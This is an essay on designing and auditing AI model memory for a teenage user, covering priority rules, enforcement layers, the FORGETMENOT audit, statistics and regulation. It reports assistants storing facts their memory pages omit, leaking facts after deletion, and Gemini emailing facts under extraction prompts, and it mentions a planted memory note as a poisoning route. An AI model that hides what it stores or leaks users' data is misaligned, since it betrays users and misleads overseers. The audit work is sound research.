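A tester can have a user mention an antidepressant while asking why they are tired, wait for the background process to run, and then read both stores. Any entry that reveals the drug or the depression is a failure. The company should also decide in advance how many failures would stop it from releasing a new version, because no assistant will follow the rule every time.

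Writing the rule out in full revealed the need for an exception for carers. Without that exception, a father could not ask the assistant to remember his toddler's nut allergy. The vague version of the rule has the same problem, but it is harder to notice.

### An order of priority

When a rule about memory conflicts with something else, the assistant can follow this order:

1. protecting someone from imminent danger;
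2. the user's instruction;
3. a parent's instruction;
4. being helpful.

The law comes before all four priorities. In the US, for example, the parent of a child under 13 keeps the right to review and delete the child's data. Each priority also applies only as far as necessary. Danger can justify a short safety note about Maya, but not a record of her sexuality.

A teenager's instructions about memory, such as how to word a note or whether to delete it, take priority over a parent's, except that a parent can switch memory off and the teenager can't switch it back on. So for ordinary memory, whichever of them wants less remembered prevails. For example, a parent can't make the assistant keep a diary of a teenager's moods.

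The user's instruction has to be something the user actually said. The Model Spec, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, warns GPT against treating a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision already made. Even if the assistant correctly predicts that Maya would like her medication saved, she hasn't asked it to save it.

In this example, all four priorities conflict. Maya's mother switches memory off on Monday. On Wednesday, Maya writes that she cut herself and wants to die, then says she was joking and asks the assistant to forget the message and not tell her mother. On Friday, she opens a new chat and asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, saying it is for her biology homework.

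Danger takes priority, so the assistant keeps the safety note from Wednesday. On Friday it leaves out the dose, asks Maya whether she is safe and gives her a crisis line. If a reviewer believes she is in serious danger, her mother receives an alert despite Maya's request. Maya's instruction still applies to everything else, so the assistant keeps no other note about Wednesday and the alert doesn't reveal why she was upset. Because her mother switched memory off, the assistant doesn't use Maya's saved preference for diagrams, even though it would improve the answer. It can still explain how the liver breaks down the drug, which is probably most of what a biology teacher would want.

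The order doesn't help if two dangers conflict, for example if Maya had also written that her mother hits her. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the model should "default to inaction" when two root-level principles conflict. That is sensible when someone asks the model to do something that might be a mistake, but here it could leave a suicidal girl without help. The specification should explicitly require a reviewer to contact another adult or the emergency services in this case.

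### Where to enforce a rule

A company can enforce a memory rule in five places, and each one misses something.

| Place | What it can enforce | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | Tact, relevance, and what a letter mentions | Occasional lapses, which vary from one attempt to the next |
| Filter before saving | Keeping certain kinds of fact out of memory | Hints, wrongly labelled messages and the transcript |
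| Storage | Expiry, deletion and staff access | A fact that was wrong or mislabelled when the assistant saved it |
| Retrieval | Keeping a note away from unrelated tasks | Relevant notes in unexpected words, and facts in the current chat |
| Interface | Login checks, warnings and requests for consent | Someone who knows the passcode, and users who agree without reading |

Xu and colleagues' tool, FENCE, is a filter of the second kind in the table. It uses a model on the local computer to label messages, and users can keep a blocked conversation in the chat list without saving it to memory.

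But FENCE controls only what enters memory. Even if it keeps a conversation out of memory, the user's messages still go to Google's Gemini for an answer, and they stay in FENCE's own database until the conversation expires. Xu and colleagues did not try to protect users against model training, access by a company's staff or theft from its servers. If a company relied on such a filter alone, Maya's sexuality could be kept out of her saved memories and still be exposed if someone stole a transcript.

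Small error rates also add up. Suppose Maya mentions her sexuality once in each of ten conversations, and a filter catches 94.4% of such mentions, the rate of the best model in their test. If its errors are independent, they accumulate as leaks in messages do. The chance that at least one mention gets past it is

1 − 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 44%

For the smaller model inside FENCE, which found 81.7%, the chance is about 87%. A second check when the assistant writes the note would catch some of these misses.

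Ordinary software is more reliable when a rule requires no interpretation. Tonni wrote a program to apply memory permissions, and it agreed with a separately written version on 10,000 random inputs. But someone first had to tell the program which person, task and purpose each request involved.

Deciding whether a new request continues an old task was much harder. The test used 24 invented pairs of requests, 12 of which continued the same task. Exact matching of task names recognised only 3 of the 12 continuations. A measure of similarity in meaning accepted 23 of the 24 pairs, so it hardly distinguished continuations from new tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised 11 of the 12 continuations and made no mistakes on the other pairs. The test was small and its correct answers came from an AI-assisted draft, but it suggests that it is sensible to have a language model classify the request and ordinary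 software then apply the rule.

A product's software should enforce some rules without relying on the model. In OpenAI's order of authority, text that a tool returns to the model has no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction gives it some. If a product retrieves notes through a tool, this helps protect against a planted note such as "The user agrees to share everything", but the model might also ignore a genuine note that reads "Do not alert linked parent". The software that sends alerts should check for that instruction itself.

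### The complete rules for Maya

The table applies the template to all five of Maya's facts, assuming that memory is lawfully on. The entry for "Last spring's self-harm" includes what changes if a new and serious sign appears.

| | Medication for depression | Bisexuality | Last spring's self-harm | Brother in rehab | Likes diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose fact | Maya's | Maya's | Maya's | Her brother's | Maya's |
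| Trigger for saving | Her request | Her request, after a warning about who could see it | None; a new serious sign triggers a safety note | Her request, for the shorter note only | Automatic |
| Wording | Drug's name and date, no diagnosis | Only the words she chooses | In a safety note, what she wrote and when | "Home is stressful at the moment" | "Likes diagrams in explanations" |
| Lifetime | Ask after three months; don't rely on it until she confirms | Until she removes it; reminder after three months | 30 days for a safety note | 30 days | No fixed limit |
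| Permitted uses | Questions about medicines and supplements; name it openly to her | Only when she raises the subject | Safety note only, if a later chat raises a serious concern | Workload and tone, without mentioning it | Explanations to Maya |
| Who can see it | Maya, after a login check | Maya, after a login check | Safety system and the reviewers who need it | Maya, after a login check | Maya, after a login check |
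| Deletion | On request, with an offer to delete the chats too | On request, with an offer to delete the chats too | Safety note expires; the company deletes it before any sale | On request or expiry; old chats must not recreate it | On request |
| In a conflict | Asking what she takes now comes before relying on the note | Her privacy comes before a more helpful answer | Present danger comes before her request to forget | His privacy comes before a fuller note | Her request in the current chat comes first |

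Maya's parents can switch the ordinary notes off, but they can't read or delete them. None of the notes may influence advertising. The first four must stay out of any text meant for someone else unless Maya asks in that conversation for the fact to be included. Her liking for diagrams should not affect such a text either.

### Can fixed rules capture context?

One objection to such a table is that privacy depends on context, and nobody can list every context in advance. For example, a novelist's notes about a traumatised character look like a sensitive disclosure but aren't one. OpenAI partly agrees. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that a useful public document "has to do more than just list rules", and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't address.

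The template does include some context (whose fact it is, what the task is and who will read the answer), but it can't settle what people themselves dispute. When Xu and colleagues tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, its balanced accuracy was 97% on labels that all three researchers agreed on and 66% on labels that divided them. Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on messages that belong in a category and on those that don't, so guessing would score about 50%. A more capable model might not do much better on the disputed labels, because the "correct" label was only a two-to-one vote.

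Leaving everything to the model's judgment also makes failures hard to diagnose. If the assistant reveals a teenager's sexuality to her mother, and its only rule was "use good judgment", the company can't tell whether the model misapplied the rule or the rule was bad. Fixed rules make most sense where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, as with keeping secrets, sending alerts and deleting memories. Judgment is better for tone, relevance and harmless preferences that nobody would write a rule about.

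A fixed rule will still sometimes give the wrong answer. If Maya asks for help writing to a new psychiatrist, the default keeps her medication out of the letter, although a psychiatrist needs to know about it. The assistant can ask, "Do you want to include any medicines you take?" and add the drug if she says yes. Maya has to answer one extra question, but without the default the assistant might mention the drug in a letter to her employer.

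## Testing whether the rules are followed

A company can write good rules for Maya's five facts and still release an assistant that breaks them. Testers outside the company can find many of these failures with ordinary accounts if they know in advance what the assistant should remember, where it may use each fact and when it should forget it.

### An audit in seven steps

The testers play invented users like Maya and never recruit a real teenager.

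1. Create accounts that match in age, country, plan and settings. Tell one group Maya's facts, and keep the rest as controls that never hear them.
2. Work the facts into ordinary conversations, each with a marker, meaning a detail too unusual for the assistant to guess. Maya's girlfriend could have a rare name, and her liking for diagrams could become a liking for diagrams drawn like subway maps.
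3. Wait a week, so that any background process has time to update the memory summary.
4. Copy everything the product shows the user, including the memory page and the downloadable data. Do this before asking about any fact, because the question itself enters the chat history.
5. Ask for unrelated help, such as a geometry problem or a birthday message, and have the assistant send an email to an address the testers own. Then make requests that need the facts. Finally, ask about each fact without giving away the answer.
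6. Delete the facts with the controls an ordinary user has.
7. Repeat the requests and questions after two days, and again after the company's own deadline for deletion, which for OpenAI is usually 30 days.

These steps produce five measures.

| Measure | What to calculate | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly saved | Share of facts the rules exclude that entered memory anyway | 4 and 5 |
| Wrongly forgotten | Share of facts the rules keep that the assistant fails to use when needed | 5 |
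| Wrongly used | Share of answers and actions influenced by a fact that didn't belong there | 5 |
| Hidden from the user | Share of stored facts missing from everything the product shows | 4 and 5 |
| Surviving deletion | Share of deleted facts that the assistant still reveals or uses | 7 |

If the assistant names Maya's girlfriend, it may have read a saved memory or searched an old chat. The testers can tell which by deleting the chats but keeping the saved memories in some accounts, then asking again.

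The control accounts show how often the assistant guesses correctly. They also show whether a remembered fact affects answers that don't mention it. Suppose the testers ask the assistant for 20 job suggestions from every account, and people who don't know which account is which rate how demanding the jobs are. If accounts where the user mentioned depression get easier jobs than the control accounts, the assistant has used the fact wrongly.

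### What the FORGETMENOT audit found

Jarin and colleagues used a similar procedure for FORGETMENOT. They began with nine products. Meta AI and Perplexity dropped their memory features during the study, Grok's bot detection blocked automated testing, and Mistral's free plan allowed only about 25 messages a day. That left ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, which they tested on free accounts.

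The team invented two people with 83 personal facts each, from blood type to self-harm, and gave the facts rare but plausible values. In one set of accounts, these people mentioned the facts in passing while asking for help. In another, they pasted in text, such as an email, that contained the facts and a word like "remember". The team then deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. It checked the memory page, asked the assistant "What do you remember about me?" and then asked about each fact separately. The study took about 3,800 conversations and 400 hours of automated testing.

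The table gives the number of facts out of 83 for the accounts that mentioned them in passing. A fact counts as stored if any of the three methods found it. The last column gives the share of answers, across both sets of accounts, that revealed a fact after the team had also deleted the saved memories.

| Assistant | Stored | On the memory page | In answer to the general question | Answers that leaked after deletion |
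|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 26 | 17.8% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 35 | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 15 | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 14 | 3.7% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 5 | 2.1% |

Asking about each fact revealed an average of 21 percentage points more than the memory page did and 19 points more than the general question did. These gaps are the source of the finding that visible memory and general questions under-report storage by about 20%. That 20% is a share of all 83 facts rather than of the facts stored, so it understates the problem for some users. ChatGPT stored 67 facts, and its memory page left out 34 of them, about half, while Claude's page left out 5 of 26. Gemini and Copilot raised the average gap for memory pages because theirs showed none of the facts.

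Deletion worked much better in Claude than in ChatGPT. When the team deleted the saved memories as well as the chats, the share of direct questions whose answers revealed a fact fell from 10% to under 1% for Claude, but only from 35% to 27% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's answers still revealed that one invented person had ulcerative colitis and was estranged from their parents.

These leaks don't prove that a company broke a promise, because the team waited only 48 hours, and OpenAI allows itself 30 days to delete data. The team's listed deletion steps for ChatGPT also leave out the memory summary, which may have kept some facts. The study describes no control accounts, so a lucky guess about someone's marital status could count as a leak, though a lucky guess of ulcerative colitis is unlikely. Copilot's results are the most puzzling, because after deletion it revealed facts in 24% of answers to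 direct questions in one set of accounts and 2% in the other. The study used only two invented people, so one odd account can change a result a great deal.

Test results also depend on how the tester asks. Copilot denied knowing a birth date when the team asked directly, then gave it when a task called for it. In one part of the study, Replika never revealed health facts when asked directly, but always did when a task needed them. Testers who asked only direct questions, such as "Do you remember my illness?", would have missed both cases.

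Pasted text caused Copilot to store 54 facts instead of 33, and Claude 39 instead of 26. In a smaller comparison with 12 facts, most assistants stored more from pasted text than from a user's direct request to remember. Someone who pastes in a relative's email that ends "please remember I'm in hospital" has not asked the assistant to save anything, so every audit should include a case like this.

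Jarin and colleagues could test tool actions only in Gemini, because the other assistants didn't send emails on their own. Under prompts designed to draw facts out, Gemini put 59 of the 83 facts into an email at least once, including a miscarriage and a family's rejection of someone who came out as gay. Overall, 32% of attempts leaked the fact. These results show what an attacker could achieve, but an ordinary request for an email would probably leak less.

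### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers ask for 300 birthday messages and none reveals Maya's sexuality. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be about 1%. The chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and the largest rate that 95% confidence leaves open is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 1%

If no trial fails, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 messages without a failure. If one of the 300 messages leaks, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

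Small rates also add up, as they do for leaks in repeated messages. If each conversation has a 5% chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak in 20 conversations is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Even at 1%, the rate that 300 clean trials can't exclude, the chance over 20 conversations is 18%.

Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, but they often aren't. If an assistant wrongly saved Maya's sexuality in one account, every message from that account is at risk, while another account may be safe. A 5% average could then mean that 5% of users have leaks all the time and everyone else has none, rather than that 64% of users have at least one.

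Testers therefore need many accounts as well as many messages. A common correction divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of trials in each account and ρ measures how alike the results within one account are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different accounts) to 1 (identical). With 30 messages from each of ten accounts and ρ = 0.2, the 300 messages are worth only about 44 independent ones. No failures would then leave open a true rate of nearly 7%. One message from each of 300 accounts would be much better evidence, but it takes far longer to set up.

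### Why a test must reward remembering

FORGETMENOT measures what assistants store and reveal, but not whether they remember what users need. An assistant that forgets everything would get the best possible score because it never leaks information.

Suppose an audit plants 100 facts, 60 that the rules exclude from memory and 40 that should be kept, such as allergies and access needs. An assistant with no memory saves none of the 60 but also forgets all 40. If the audit reports only wrong saving, this assistant gets a perfect score. If it reports the share of correct decisions, the assistant gets 60%, which may look acceptable. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correct in each group, is 50%, the same as for an assistant that saves everything.

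The 100 samples in PersistBench that require memory serve as a control of this kind. Pulipaka and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's results on them and its results on the two kinds of misuse, so a model that avoids misusing memories may still fail to use them when it should.

An audit should set a separate limit for each measure before testing starts. With one combined score, an assistant could make up for revealing a teenager's sexuality by remembering more favourite recipes. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* rejects averaging because strengths in some areas could offset failures that cost lives. The limits should also depend on the fact being tested. Forgetting one time in ten that Maya likes diagrams would be a nuisance, but forgetting a nut allergy that often would be dangerous.

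### Test accounts and donated data

Testers know exactly what they told the assistant through a test account, so they can detect when it failed to save an allergy or saved something it shouldn't have. They can also delete information and compare the account with a control. But because they choose what to disclose, they will miss failures that nobody on the team thought of.

Data donated by real users contain surprises that a test account would lack. Dash and colleagues recruited people who had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. A test account would have to run for months to build up a similar history, and it still wouldn't contain a real person's mixture of work, jokes and worries.

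However, researchers can't tell from a donated file what the company left out. The file also seldom shows what the user wanted the assistant to remember, so they have to ask the user. Because Dash and colleagues started from the memories ChatGPT had written, they couldn't count facts that ChatGPT should have saved but didn't.

Donors aren't typical either. Nearly three-quarters of these 80 were men, and all were adults. People with the most painful chats may be the least willing to donate them, or may have already deleted them.

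The two methods work best in sequence. Researchers can first look for unexpected failures in donated data, such as a question about a band that the assistant saved as a musical taste, and then build test accounts that repeat the situation hundreds of times.

### When an automated judge disagrees with people

Audits use language models as judges because nobody can carefully read 60,000 replies. How far these judges can be trusted depends on what they have to decide. In FORGETMENOT, GPT-4.1 checked whether answers contained a known fact, and it agreed with people on 99% of 500 answers. GPT-4o had the harder task of labelling memories for Dash and colleagues. Two people who labelled the same sample agreed with each other 88% of the time, while GPT-4o's agreement rate was only 74%.

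Even a judge that is right 99% of the time may not be accurate enough when failures are rare. In one set of accounts, Claude was judged to have revealed deleted facts in 0.6% of its answers to direct questions. A judge that wrongly flags 6 in every 1,000 clean answers would produce that figure even if Claude had leaked nothing.

Testers can correct for a judge's errors if they have measured them:

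p = (q − f) / (s − f)

The corrected failure rate is p = (q − f) / (s − f), where q is the share of answers the judge flags, f is the share of clean answers it flags by mistake, and s is the share of real failures it catches. Suppose a judge flags 5% of answers and catches 95% of real failures. The corrected rate is about 4.3% if the judge wrongly flags 1% of clean answers, but only about 1.1% if it wrongly flags 4%.

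For a serious failure, such as revealing a teenager's sexuality, a person should read every answer the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. When reviewers disagree, as they might about whether a birthday message hints at a secret, the audit should report how they split. Using a judge from a different company than the assistant may also help, since related models could make the same mistakes.

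### Simulated teenagers and changing products

Testers who play teenagers can't be sure that they behave like real ones. Torney lists this among the field's unsolved problems in *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, and says it applies to the Youth AI Safety Institute's own work too. FORGETMENOT added typos and unfinished sentences to its conversations, but still put 83 facts into about 13 of them. A real 14-year-old might reveal only five facts in a year, contradict two of them and deny another.

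Many tests also send prompts directly to the model through a programming interface, which is cheap but leaves out the product's memory, parental controls and crisis safeguards. So the Institute's staff and child-safety experts hold conversations through accounts set to a particular age. Some test accounts should also be months old, because the tests of parental alerts did not establish whether an account's history affects the system's behavior.

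A full assessment by this slower method can take weeks, Torney notes, and the product may have changed by the time anyone reads the results. FORGETMENOT tested Claude in June and July 2026, before Anthropic made it leave sensitive topics out of memory by default. The audit's figure of 26 stored facts is therefore a poor guide to what Claude saves now.

A product change can also help testers. The Youth AI Safety Institute compared ChatGPT before and after the August launch by running the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts. Because OpenAI introduced the features gradually, the testers first had to confirm that each account had them. Anyone auditing an assistant's memory should likewise record the date of every answer, run the control accounts on the same days as the others, and repeat a short set of prompts every week. If the control accounts suddenly behave differently too, the product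 has probably changed.

### Safety notes and users in distress

Outsiders can't see OpenAI's safety summaries, but they can test for the effects. A tester would ask the same question about a dangerous dose from two matched accounts, having mentioned wanting to die from only one of them a few days earlier. If that account gets a more careful answer, ChatGPT has probably used the earlier conversation. Repeating the test with new pairs, and waiting two, four or eight weeks between the mention and the question, would roughly show how long the summaries last. These tests wouldn't show whether a summary is accurate, who has read it or whether it includes something irrelevant, such as Maya's sexuality.

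If OpenAI's reviewers are busy with simulated crises, someone in actual danger may wait longer. Testers should simulate few crises and give a list of the test accounts to a trusted intermediary, who could step in before a reviewer calls the police.

Nobody should plant a fake disclosure in a distressed user's account, or withhold a safety note from some suicidal users to see what happens to them. A company could ethically compare two versions of a safeguard, such as notes that last 30 days and notes that last 45, if experts don't know which is better. An independent ethics committee should approve the comparison first and be able to stop it early.

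Researchers can also learn from past conversations that adults choose to donate. Donors should be able to remove chats before anyone reads them, and should have someone to talk to if rereading a conversation from a bad night upsets them. Asking a parent to consent to a teenager's donation could again expose what the teenager had disclosed.

### What auditors can see now

Most outside researchers have only a customer's access, and message limits and bot detection restrict their testing. Some regulators can demand much more. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, a European data-protection authority can obtain all the personal data it needs for an investigation and, subject to national procedure, enter a company's premises. These powers are enough to inspect a memory store, but the authority has to open a case and have staff who know what to look for.

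Under *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to judge whether the provider complies with the Act when other information is insufficient. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request as much access as the provider's employees have. This can include access to the servers that host the model and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. The Commission can also have the provider switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did.

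The Commission's powers under Article 92 concern the model, while memory is mostly software around it. Access to the system's state might extend to the notes the model receives, but a company could dispute that. The Commission can appoint independent experts, but Article 92 gives other researchers no right to take part.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, may provide another way to test compliance. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that, from January 2027, OpenAI will have to commission independent audits and give vetted researchers data for studying systemic risks. These duties clearly cover ChatGPT's search function. It is still unclear whether they cover ordinary chats, where people disclose most of what a memory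 holds. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

*Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes a California statute that the governor signed on September 10. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs, which probably includes some general assistants. From July 1, 2027, operators that allow children must assess risks before they release a chatbot, submit to independent audits and turn persistent conversational memory off by default for children. In California, as in England, a company that planned to give 16-year-olds schoolwork-only memory from the start would probably have to wait for them to switch it on. A tester can easily check the default by opening a new account as a 16-year-old, mentioning a marked fact and asking about it in another chat.

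An earlier version of the bill would have required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury, according to the summary CalMatters published. That would discourage false reports, but an honest auditor who sees only the memory page could still certify a product that stores much more than the page shows.

To check all of Maya's rules, auditors would need

- test accounts of any age that the company's systems treat like everyone else's;
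- every record about those accounts, including safety notes and a log of which notes the model received for each answer;
- a way to move an account's clock forward, so that they can test a 12-month expiry in an afternoon;
- notice of any change to the model or the memory during the audit;
- totals for real users, such as how many have a safety note and how many notes reviewers later judged to be mistaken.

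None of this requires reading a real user's chats. Legal protection for good-faith testing would help too, because companies' terms often forbid automated accounts.

Auditors also need to be independent of the companies they test. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The Youth AI Safety Institute gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates. It says it keeps full editorial control, and its harsh rating of ChatGPT suggests that it does. Publishing the prompts and answers, with dangerous details removed, would let others check the results without trusting the auditor.
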